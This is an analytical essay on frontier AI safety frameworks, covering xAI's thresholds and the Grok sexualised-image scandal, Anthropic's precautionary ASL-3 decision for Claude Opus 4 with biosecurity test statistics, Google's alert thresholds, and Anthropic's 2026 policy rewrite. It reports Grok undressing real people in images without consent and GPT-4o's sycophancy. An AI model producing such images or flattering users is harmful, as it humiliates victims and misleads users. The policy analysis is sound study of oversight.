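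The framework's coverage was also narrow. In it, xAI cited OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update and said that it measured sycophancy in its own models, but it set no cut-off for sycophancy or for images.

Around the turn of 2026, users of X found that they could post a photograph of a real person and have Grok digitally undress them. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that Grok had posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women, 41% of the posts reviewed. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that Grok posted them over nine days.

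The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, produced a higher estimate. It sampled 20,000 of about 4.6 million images and found that 65% were sexualised, which implies a total of roughly three million. Some 23,000 of these appeared to show children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the group used an AI tool to classify the images. The group also did not look at the prompts, so it could not separate altered photographs of real people from invented ones. There is little doubt that the number of images was large, but the number of people harmed is uncertain.

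Grok could have met both of xAI's conditions and still made all of these images. xAI may have had other checks, but the closest one in its framework is a general policy of training models to refuse requests that show clear criminal intent and risk severe harm. xAI set no score for that policy outside biology and chemistry.

On 30 December 2025, at about the time the wave began, xAI published a revised framework (xAI, 2025). It kept the same two conditions and adopted California's legal definition of catastrophic risk, which requires a single incident to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A million humiliations in separate incidents would not meet that definition.

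xAI also presented Grok's presence on X as a safety advantage, since the company could watch public conversations and respond rapidly. The images were posts on that same platform. According to Engadget, xAI limited image editing to paying users on 9 January, and X restricted the undressing of real people five days later. Reuters found that Grok continued to make sexualised images of people even when users stated that the subjects had not consented, as reported in *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026).

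The feature's placement on X probably mattered as much as the model's ability. Many models can edit a photograph, but on X anyone could request an edit in public and the platform would spread the result. When the European Commission opened an investigation in January, it asked whether X had assessed the risks of Grok's functions before adding them to its service, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026). A rule that applies only to new model releases can miss dangers introduced by a new feature.

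xAI has since removed both numbers. In the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) relies on risk tiers and an overall judgement of the evidence. It may now reassess a model after a serious incident, or when building the model into xAI's systems materially increases the risk, and either condition could have applied to the Grok images. But the four main areas of risk are weapons, hacking, loss of control and large-scale manipulation, and there is still no criterion for intimate images. The new framework is broader than the old one and much harder to check.

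### Whether catastrophe rules should cover everyday harms

A defender of these frameworks can reply that they were never meant to deal with flattery or fake nudes. A rule that can halt a release is drastic, so it makes sense to reserve it for irreparable disasters. The GPT-4o case also partly supports Karnofsky's preference for watching and responding when harm builds up gradually, since OpenAI saw the problem within days and reversed the update in about another day. Extra criteria would also compete with work on catastrophic risks for limited staff.

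Other laws also cover many everyday harms. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) asks whether Europe needs more AI regulation or should enforce the rules it already has. So far enforcement has been slow. The British regulator Ofcom opened its investigation of X on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026) and was still deciding in October whether X had broken the law.

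Weidinger and colleagues reject a sharp division between established and emerging risks. They found that tests for established harms, such as bias and threats to child safety, need largely the same methods, infrastructure and institutions as tests for emerging ones, such as help with bioweapons. Their evidence comes from one company's experience, and they didn't compare it with a company that kept the two kinds of testing separate. Even if the tests share methods, the thresholds don't all have to be in one document.

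xAI's own rule suggests that they are right about the methods. The company already had a set of restricted questions and counted how often the model answered them. It could have done the same with images, by asking Grok to undress invented adults in pictures made for the purpose. This test would be more direct than the one for biology, because the output is itself the harm and nobody has to guess what a user could do with it in a laboratory.

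However, the cut-off would have to be different, because the main worry here is volume, whereas with weapons it is one determined person. If users made three million such requests, a model that complied with 1 in 20 would still produce 150,000 images. Sycophancy is harder to test for than either, because people disagree about where warmth becomes flattery.

The defender is right that a framework for catastrophes can leave these harms to another document. But a company should still have some test that can stop a release over a harm it already knows about, and OpenAI had none for sycophancy. Watching and responding also works much better for some harms than for others. OpenAI could replace the flattering model for everyone in a day because it ran on the company's own computers. X could restrict the feature, but it could not recall images that people had already saved.

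## Claude Opus 4 and a threshold that could not be ruled out

Before releasing Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, in May 2025, Anthropic ran many tests of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The results didn't settle the question, so Anthropic released the model with stronger safeguards, even though it had not found that the model had crossed the threshold that required them.

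### The rule in May 2025

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with a deployment standard and a security standard. A model that reaches a capability threshold needs the safeguards of a higher level. When this version took effect on 14 May, every Claude model was at ASL-2.

The relevant threshold for Opus 4 was CBRN-3, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain or make such weapons and use them. Anthropic considered attackers with funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise, and compared what they could achieve with the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It acknowledged in footnotes that this comparison is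 hard to make in practice and that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold.

Under the policy, Anthropic could keep a model at ASL-2 only if it showed that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold. It had to identify the most likely routes to harm, produce strong test evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, show that testers with an attacker's resources couldn't get the model to show those skills, and forecast how much the model's results might improve before the next round of tests. If it could not show all this, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

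Earlier versions relied more on numbers. The 2023 policy specified its tests in advance and set a sixfold buffer in effective compute. Version 2.0, in October 2024, dropped both because Anthropic no longer thought the science was good enough to determine how large a buffer should be. It also allowed six months of accumulated improvements between full assessments, up from three.

Version 2.1, in March 2025, added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time Anthropic developed models at the current one. Version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard by excluding sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that process model weights. As news of Opus 4 came out, a post titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum.

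These changes left more to the company's judgement. But the burden of proof still favoured caution more than it does under an ordinary threshold, where a developer can wait for evidence of danger before it acts.

### What ASL-3 required

The ASL-3 deployment standard requires safeguards that withstand persistent attempts at misuse. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the main safeguard, a set of separate language models called classifiers. They monitor prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful content, at first only content related to biological weapons.

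The classifiers are mainly meant to block universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get round a model's safeguards. Anthropic was less concerned about single facts that anyone can look up, because it thought an attacker would need the model's help repeatedly over a long period. It also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, checked past conversations for misuse, and let vetted customers apply for exemptions.

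The ASL-3 security standard requires strong protection of the weights against most thieves, including criminal gangs, terrorist groups and corporate spies, but not against state hackers who target Anthropic specifically. Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls. Employees now need a second person's approval to access the weights. The company also began to limit how fast data can leave its secure systems, which would delay a thief because the weights are so large. Security work occupied 5.2% of its staff, near the bottom of the 5–10% range expected under its policy.

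Without these safeguards, Anthropic would have needed temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If it could not provide them, its policy would have required it to withdraw the model from use or, if the weakness was in security, to delete the weights. Anthropic avoided this problem by deciding, after it released its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to apply ASL-3 to its next leading model whether or not the tests showed a need. It wanted the protections in place before they became necessary, and it expected to need practice in running them.

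### The evidence on Opus 4

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) covers Opus 4 and a less capable model released with it, Claude Sonnet 4. Nearly all the published evidence on weapons is about biology. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own, and a US government agency assessed nuclear and radiological risks without publishing the results.

| Type of test | Anthropic's stated line | Opus 4's result |
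|---|---|---|
| People write a plan with or without the model | Uplift of 2.8 times or less is acceptable; 5 times or more adds significant risk | 2.53 times |
| The model works alone on two long, multi-step tasks | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72%, with five attempts allowed |
| Questions on specialist knowledge | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | Beat experts on 17 |
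| Virology questions with images | The experts' average of 22.1% | Above the line, as was Sonnet 3.7 |
| Biosecurity experts question the model over three days | None; the experts wrote a report | Substantially more risk in some areas, but also critical errors |

In the planning trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Every participant made at least one critical error.

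Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was below 2.8, so the risk was acceptable by Anthropic's own figure, but the company judged the result too close to that threshold to rule out ASL-3. The small groups justify that caution. Anthropic gives a margin of 13 points either way on both the control score and the Opus 4 score, so the ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50 to 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 to 12). Both errors are unlikely to be that large at once, but a trial of this size can't distinguish an uplift of 2.5 from one of 2.8.

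Another flaw was that no model could have reached the upper threshold, an uplift of 5. With the control group at 25%, even a perfect score with the model gives an uplift of only 4. Anthropic's alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also out of reach if it means the difference between the two scores, which could be at most 0.75. The trial could hardly have confirmed the danger, even though it could fail to rule it out.

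Sonnet 4 scored 55% and about 64% on the long tasks. Both scores were above the rule-out line, so neither ruled out the danger. Anthropic's procedure for that middle zone is to look at further evidence, and it kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 because of the model's other results. Opus 4, by contrast, got stronger safeguards despite an acceptable score in the planning trial. Both decisions are defensible, but an outsider with only the policy and the scores could not have predicted them. Anthropic also kept some biological thresholds and results secret because they were sensitive.

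Anthropic called its decision to apply ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 "precautionary" and "provisional". It was confident that the model did not need ASL-4, and said it might return to ASL-2 if further work showed that those protections were enough.

### Ruling in and ruling out

Most of Anthropic's tests are meant to show that a model has not reached a capability threshold. To show that it has, Anthropic needs evidence that the model succeeds consistently at realistic tasks, usually from a trial with human participants.

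A test result may not show whether a model has reached a threshold. In an invented example, a model passes 16 of 40 tasks, or 40%, and the developer thinks the danger begins at 50%. The 40 tasks are only a sample of the work an attacker might need done, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. The usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the score and *n* the number of tasks. Here it is about 15 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 25% to 55%, which includes the developer's threshold.

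The interval includes 50%, so the developer can't rule out that the model has reached the threshold. The developer also can't conclude that the model has reached it, since most of the interval lies below 50%. By the same formula, a score of 14 or lower would rule the threshold out, a score of 26 or higher would indicate that the model had reached it, and any score in between would be inconclusive. If the model passed 160 of 400 comparable tasks, the interval would shrink to between 35% and 45%, and the developer could rule the threshold out. But experts may need weeks to build and grade a realistic task, and few developers have hundreds of them.

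If the developer adds a 15-point buffer, safeguards become necessary at 35%, or 14 passes. The table shows how often a model would reach this threshold, depending on its true success rate (the rate it would achieve over an unlimited number of such tasks).

| True success rate | Alarm at 50% (20 passes) | Alarm at 35% (14 passes) |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, well below the danger | Under 1% of the time | 30% |
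| 40%, below the danger | 13% | 79% |
| 50%, at the danger point | 56% | 98% |

Adding a buffer cuts the share of dangerous models that the test misses from 44% to about 2%, but the test then also flags nearly a third of models that are well below the danger threshold. Each false alarm may lead to months of security work and leave legitimate researchers' questions unanswered.

This fifteen-point buffer is about equal to the margin of error on a 40-task test, so it covers only bad luck in the choice of tasks. It leaves no room for growth in the model's ability before the next test, or for ability that the testers failed to find.

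### What a score can miss

Testers may not bring out everything a model can do, a shortfall known as the elicitation gap. If better tools had let the model in the example pass six more tasks, it would have scored 55%, at the top of the interval. A margin of error does not account for this gap, because it applies only to the model as the testers set it up.

Anthropic's policy required testers to assume that an attacker could jailbreak the model or steal its weights. They therefore tested versions without the training to refuse harmful requests, gave those versions search and specialist software, and revised the prompts after studying failures. They also tested versions saved at different points in training, and decision-makers saw the best score any version achieved.

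On one of the long tasks, the finished model unexpectedly scored higher than the versions without refusal training, which the testers had used to avoid refusals. Testers can't always know in advance which version of a model will show its full ability.

The scoring method also matters. On a set of unusual biology questions, Opus 4 averaged 45%, but it reached 81% when testers counted only its best answer in 30 attempts. Anthropic used the average, arguing that an attacker couldn't tell which answer was right. That seems sensible when answers are hard to check, but a patient attacker who could check them would get closer to 81%.

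Opus 4 also did too well on some older tests for them to be informative, a problem known as saturation. Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts on the virology questions, so Opus 4's higher score added little. Opus 4 also saturated a programming task that Anthropic used to rule out an early level of autonomy. The threshold was success in 20% of trials, and Opus 4 succeeded in 33%. Anthropic stopped treating the task as a valid way to rule anything out, but did not conclude from this one task that the model had reached that level of autonomy. Anthropic wrote in its activation report that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold.

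### The zone of ambiguity and the laboratory trial

When Anthropic announced its rewritten policy in February 2026, it admitted that its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. It described biological risk as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high. The company had also supported a long laboratory trial, but it found the results ambiguous and said that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

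That trial was probably the one described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), published the same month. The Frontier Model Forum, through which Anthropic works with other developers, helped fund the study, which is the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with practical work of this kind.

The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody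 taught them how to do the tasks, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

AI made no detectable difference on the main measure, which was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Other results suggest a modest benefit. The group with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI hindered people, to 2.62.

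The trial was too small for the low success rates it found. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The pooled estimate is better evidence, and it makes a very large effect unlikely. Its upper limit of 2.62 is slightly below the 2.8 that Anthropic had called acceptable.

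Opus 4 was one of the models in the trial, so the result gives some reassurance that it did not greatly help untrained people. But the participants received their materials and did each task separately, whereas a real attacker would have to obtain everything and complete the whole project. Many participants also made limited use of the models. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. More skilled users might have benefited more from the same models, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case.

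The models were also about to become outdated. Participants only got access to GPT-5 on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended, and the results appeared six months after that. If a rule requires this kind of evidence, decisions made under it will always concern older models.

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, try to make such studies more decisive. They point out that existing studies differ in whom they count as a novice, what they compare the model with and how they score the results, and they propose setting all three in advance. They would also measure separately how much a model helps people write a new plan and how much it helps them improve an existing one.

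Under the Amazon framework, uplift is material only if it is large enough to matter and statistically significant. This reverses the burden of proof in Anthropic's 2025 policy. If a trial is too small to detect a real effect, the result under the Amazon framework would be no material uplift. Under Anthropic's policy, the same trial would fail to rule out the danger, and the company would have to add safeguards. Agreeing on methods in advance makes studies easier to compare, but somebody still has to decide whether an inconclusive result should require safeguards.

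### Google's early warning on hacking

Google DeepMind also uses a safety buffer. Its framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on those models, explains that testers compare each result with an alert threshold well below the critical level. Google aims to set this threshold low enough that if a model stays below it, later models are unlikely to reach the critical level before the next regular tests.

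Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks in 2025, but not the critical level. In one set of tests, where the model had to carry out attacks on its own, it solved 74 of 76 easy challenges, 11 of 13 medium ones and only 1 of 13 hard ones. An alert is useful for a model like this, which is clearly past the beginner's stage but not yet an expert. Google could step up its testing and prepare safeguards without claiming that the model was dangerous.

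*Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an analysis by ConductAtlas, an archive of company documents, reports that the later Gemini 3 Pro also reached the alert level, which led Google to run extra tests on the next version. It also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in early 2026, reached the alert level but not the critical level. The buffer between the two levels may have given Google most of a year to prepare, or the alert level may have been set so low that reaching it was no longer very informative. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing how far each model was from the critical level.

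People outside Google also learned of the first alert late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report, which critics called a breach of its public commitments, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). An early warning helps only the developer prepare if no one else can see it.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that Anthropic published detailed hacking results for Opus 4 but had set no formal threshold for hacking. Anthropic's policy listed cyber operations as an ability to keep under review, so no score on those tests would have automatically required ASL-3.

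### Whether precaution weakens the warning

Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would also influence rivals and governments. When a model crossed one, the company would add safeguards and use the evidence to urge them to do the same. In 2026 it acknowledged that this attempt to influence others had mostly failed. It had added the safeguards, but its own uncertainty left it with "a weak external case" that others should act.

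Precaution probably contributed to this. A government official who hears that a company can't rule out a danger learns little about how likely the danger is. If the company says the same about every new model, people may stop listening. Precaution may also weaken the incentive to find out, because a company that already has safeguards in place gains less from an expensive study. Nine months after the launch of Opus 4, Anthropic still described biological risk as ambiguous.

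The signal matters because one company's safeguards only partly protect the public. An attacker blocked by Anthropic can try another developer's model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* similarly warns that some protections lose much of their value to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

The reply is that adding unnecessary safeguards does far less harm than leaving out necessary ones. If Opus 4 was harmless, Anthropic spent money on security and its classifiers blocked some legitimate questions. If the model was dangerous and Anthropic had waited for proof, that proof might have come from an attack. If safeguards cost 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 1,000 units from a dangerous model, they are worth adding whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1 in 1,000. A result such as 16 passes out of 40 leaves a much higher chance than that.

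The reply is convincing for the decision to release Opus 4. Anthropic later said that it could apply ASL-3 at reasonable cost. Other companies also took some notice of the precaution. Some introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons, and OpenAI later used the same reasoning about hacking. A company can also be cautious and still candid about its evidence, as Anthropic was when it said it had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

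The criticism has more force when safeguards are expensive. If they cost 200 units instead of 1, they are worth adding only when the chance of danger exceeds 1 in 5, so being unable to rule out danger is no longer enough reason to add them. Anthropic expected the safeguards for its higher levels to be expensive, and thought some might be impossible without help from governments and other companies. To persuade people who don't share its caution, it would then need positive evidence that a model is dangerous.

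## Why Anthropic rewrote its rule in 2026

On 24 February 2026, nine months after releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models. It kept the ASL-3 protections it had applied to Opus 4, but no longer committed to the much stricter safeguards that later models would have needed.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless the company's safeguards kept the risks acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every leading developer should do.

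| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | No general promise; delays only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| Higher safety levels | Levels reaching two steps beyond current models, though Anthropic never clearly defined ASL-4 | No numbered levels for future models; developers should make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained |
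| Theft of weights by states | Protection required at ASL-4 | Protection recommended for the whole industry |
| AI research | Two thresholds: a model that can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and one that dramatically speeds up AI progress | One threshold: a model that can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| Risks covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI research; hacking kept under review | Known and novel chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research |
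| Reports | Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers the riskiest internal models |
| Plans | Non-binding descriptions of planned ASL-3 safeguards | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public, non-binding goals |

Anthropic also changed its starting point, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI. The company used to start from strict future safeguards, which it could relax if competitors had weaker ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead.

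The policy still includes two promises to delay, both of which apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good.

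Neither promise would apply to a model that could help design new biological weapons but could not automate research. The promises also don't cover a close race in which one competitor is careless, although Anthropic considers such a race likely enough to prepare for.

### Amendments since February

Anthropic had amended the new policy four times by July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, is the latest version in METR's index.

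- **Version 3.1 (2 April):** Anthropic clarified the research threshold and stated that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it.
- **Version 3.2 (29 April):** the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps to choose Anthropic's directors, gained the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.
- **Version 3.3 (26 May):** Anthropic rewrote the threshold for novel weapons. It now covers models that can replace the world-leading specialists an attacker would otherwise have to recruit.
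- **Version 3.4 (8 July):** Anthropic changed the research threshold again. It also cut the number of employees guaranteed a fully unredacted Risk Report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

Anthropic admits that the research threshold has been difficult to define. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic will also treat the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, automated research is a plausible cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

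Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better training methods normally multiply models' effective scale by nine each year. Two normal years would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9), so the company would look for an increase of about 81 times in a single year.

Under version 3.4, the threshold isn't crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress stays constant because something else is slowing it down. For example, a chip shortage might halve the rate of progress while AI researchers double it again. The pace would look normal, although half of the progress would depend on AI. Anthropic excludes this case because the trend may simply continue. But if the shortage ended, progress could suddenly double, and the threshold would have given an early warning only if Anthropic had foreseen the change.

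### Anthropic's assessment of the old policy

Anthropic thought the old policy had been effective at getting safety work done. To meet the ASL-3 standard, its teams had built increasingly accurate classifiers against weapons misuse. Competitors had adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had begun to require developers to publish them.

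The policy had done less to persuade people outside the company, partly because the evidence on whether models had reached the thresholds was ambiguous. American politics had also shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and federal action on AI safety had made little progress.

This mattered because Anthropic had been counting on outside help by the time its models reached the higher levels. It cited a report by the research institute RAND that grades the security of model weights. According to the report, the highest grade, designed to stop priority operations by the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

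Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to comply with. It rejected this option because doing so would have undermined the purpose of the policy. Outsiders would also have found an easy standard with a familiar name harder to notice than an open rewrite.

### Karnofsky's argument about incentives

Holden Karnofsky, whose account of if-then commitments appeared in 2024, later joined Anthropic and led the rewrite. He argued that the old policy had started to distort the company's judgement of its own models:

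1. The higher thresholds were widely understood to require protection against state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross those thresholds within two years.
2. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time, except by pausing, potentially for years, or by restricting models so heavily that the effect would be similar.
3. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore do the company great damage. He thought the public would gain little, because competitors would carry on.
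4. Near a threshold the evidence is unclear, so the decision depends on judgement. The people making it are under pressure to conclude that the model has not crossed the threshold, or that the safeguards will be ready.
5. When staff think a requirement is unreasonable, they may also put their effort into meeting its letter and lose sight of its purpose.

A small distortion in a risk estimate could decide whether a company has to pause. Suppose it must pause unless its staff estimate a less than 10% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. Their honest estimate is 15%, but slightly more favourable assumptions would bring it down to 9%. No outsider could tell which figure is right, yet the company could lose a year's work if staff report the higher one. If the company only has to publish its estimate, staff have much less reason to understate it, but then even an estimate of 50% doesn't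 automatically require the company to act.

Karnofsky said he had felt this pressure himself, though he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions. His account comes from one insider who wanted the policy changed, but it is useful evidence because it describes a weakness in the company's own assessments that outsiders could not have seen.

Events just before the rewrite fit his account. Under the old policy, once a model could automate the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold. Despite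 the uncertainty, Anthropic had already chosen to address the subject by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

An earlier rule had also damaged the work it was meant to improve. In 2024, Anthropic began running rounds of tests every six months instead of every three, because the shorter interval had made teams prioritise frequent tests over better ones. The company had missed one deadline by three days because staff wanted more time to bring out the model's abilities.

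When breaking a rule has serious consequences, people are usually tempted to deny that they have broken it. The usual remedy is to have someone else do the measuring. Karnofsky supported outside review but thought it too experimental to require for every Risk Report. Truly independent reviewers are also hard to find, because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and some may become major donors to them.

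Under version 3.4, Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the report omits information important for judging the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review. Without one, most of the people who assess the risk still work for the company that wants to release the model.

### When pressure helps

Karnofsky wanted to keep some of the pressure. He credited the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak on weapons questions, which required many departments to cooperate. Engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run, while other staff dealt with blocked customers, requests for exemptions and the companies that also sell access to Claude. A public goal backed by the company's leaders gave all of them a reason to treat the work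 as important.

He had more doubts about the effect on security. The ASL-3 standard led Anthropic to hire more security staff, which he considered good. It also led the company to put a lot of effort into protecting model weights, especially by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. He worried that this had taken effort away from many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected against a wider range of attacks. Employees had also disagreed about whether the standard was meant to stop sophisticated insiders.

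The urgency disappeared for ASL-4 because its goals seemed so distant. Staff could either attempt projects that would probably fail, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. Karnofsky concluded that a target works best when it is ambitious, achievable and likely to remain worthwhile if circumstances change. He compared this to a five-kilometre race, in which trying for a personal best produces a faster time than trying for a world record.

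The Roadmap is meant to provide such targets, and Anthropic says it will try not to weaken goals simply because it cannot meet them. By April 2026 the company had started its planned "moonshot" security projects and finished an internal report on how changing its data retention policies could improve its safeguards.

A harder goal was to build an internal method that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it reached this goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

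These early results support Karnofsky only slightly. A company that chooses achievable goals is likely to meet most of them, and starting a security project is much easier than making it succeed. The bug bounty goal is better evidence because Anthropic was only moderately confident of success and had set a standard for comparison in advance. However, Anthropic chose that standard and judged the result itself.

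### Escape clauses and marginal risk

The old promise to pause was always conditional. METR's 2023 proposal allowed a developer to continue if it believed other developers' work posed unacceptably high risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them. Anthropic's policy contained a narrower exception from the start, which the company broadened in 2024. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also contains an exception.

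| Policy | When the company may use weaker safeguards | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe | AI must be helpful in the defence |
| Anthropic, from 2024 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic would press the US government to regulate the risk |
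| OpenAI, 2025 | Another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards | OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer |
| Anthropic, from 2026 | No exception needed, since most of the stricter safeguards are recommendations | If the argument depends heavily on competitors' risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report |

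OpenAI's exception is stricter than Anthropic's second one in one respect, because OpenAI must still have better safeguards than the competitor whose conduct it cites. This makes it harder for two companies to use each other as an excuse to keep lowering their standards. But OpenAI must also know what safeguards its competitor has, which may be difficult.

These exceptions rely on marginal risk, which is the risk that one company's model adds to existing risk. Absolute risk is the total risk, whoever contributes to it. A model can have low marginal risk even when absolute risk is high, if an attacker could easily use a competitor's model instead.

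Suppose five companies sell equally capable models, and the chance of a catastrophe this year is 4%. If any one company withdrew its model, attackers would switch to the others, and the chance would fall only to 3.9%. Each company can truthfully say that its marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points. Those marginal risks add up to 0.5 percentage points, but withdrawing all five models would eliminate the entire 4% risk.

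Marginal risk is therefore a reasonable guide for a company that can't influence its competitors, but a poor way to judge whether the industry is safe. Under version 3, Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if their marginal risk is small. It can still proceed when the industry-wide danger is high, but if it relies partly on marginal risk to justify doing so, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation.

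### The dispute over dropping the pause

Williams and Freund were at first mostly unhappy with the rewrite. They thought Anthropic was more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks without the promise to pause, because breaking that promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators. They also thought an actual pause would have been a credible warning. They doubt that a Risk Report would have the same effect if Anthropic concluded in it that the risk was unacceptable and then justified releasing the model anyway.

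Karnofsky replies that a pause might not be taken as a warning. As long as the evidence is ambiguous, he expects that a company pausing alone would look deluded and that its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. He also thinks that a company in the lead can more convincingly propose that everyone slow down. He does not rule out a unilateral pause in other circumstances, but he doubts that anyone could define them well enough in advance.

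Williams and Freund became more positive after studying the policy. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they thought it was better for the company to be honest about this than to leave in place a promise it would not fulfill. They also valued the new Risk Reports, which explain decisions about models used only inside the company. But they argued that Anthropic could have promised more, such as minimum staffing for its Roadmap goals. They also wrote that Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if only regulation can solve the problem of competition.

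Much of the disagreement depends on whether the world is safer with Anthropic among the leading developers. Anthropic argues that if careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace of development, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research.

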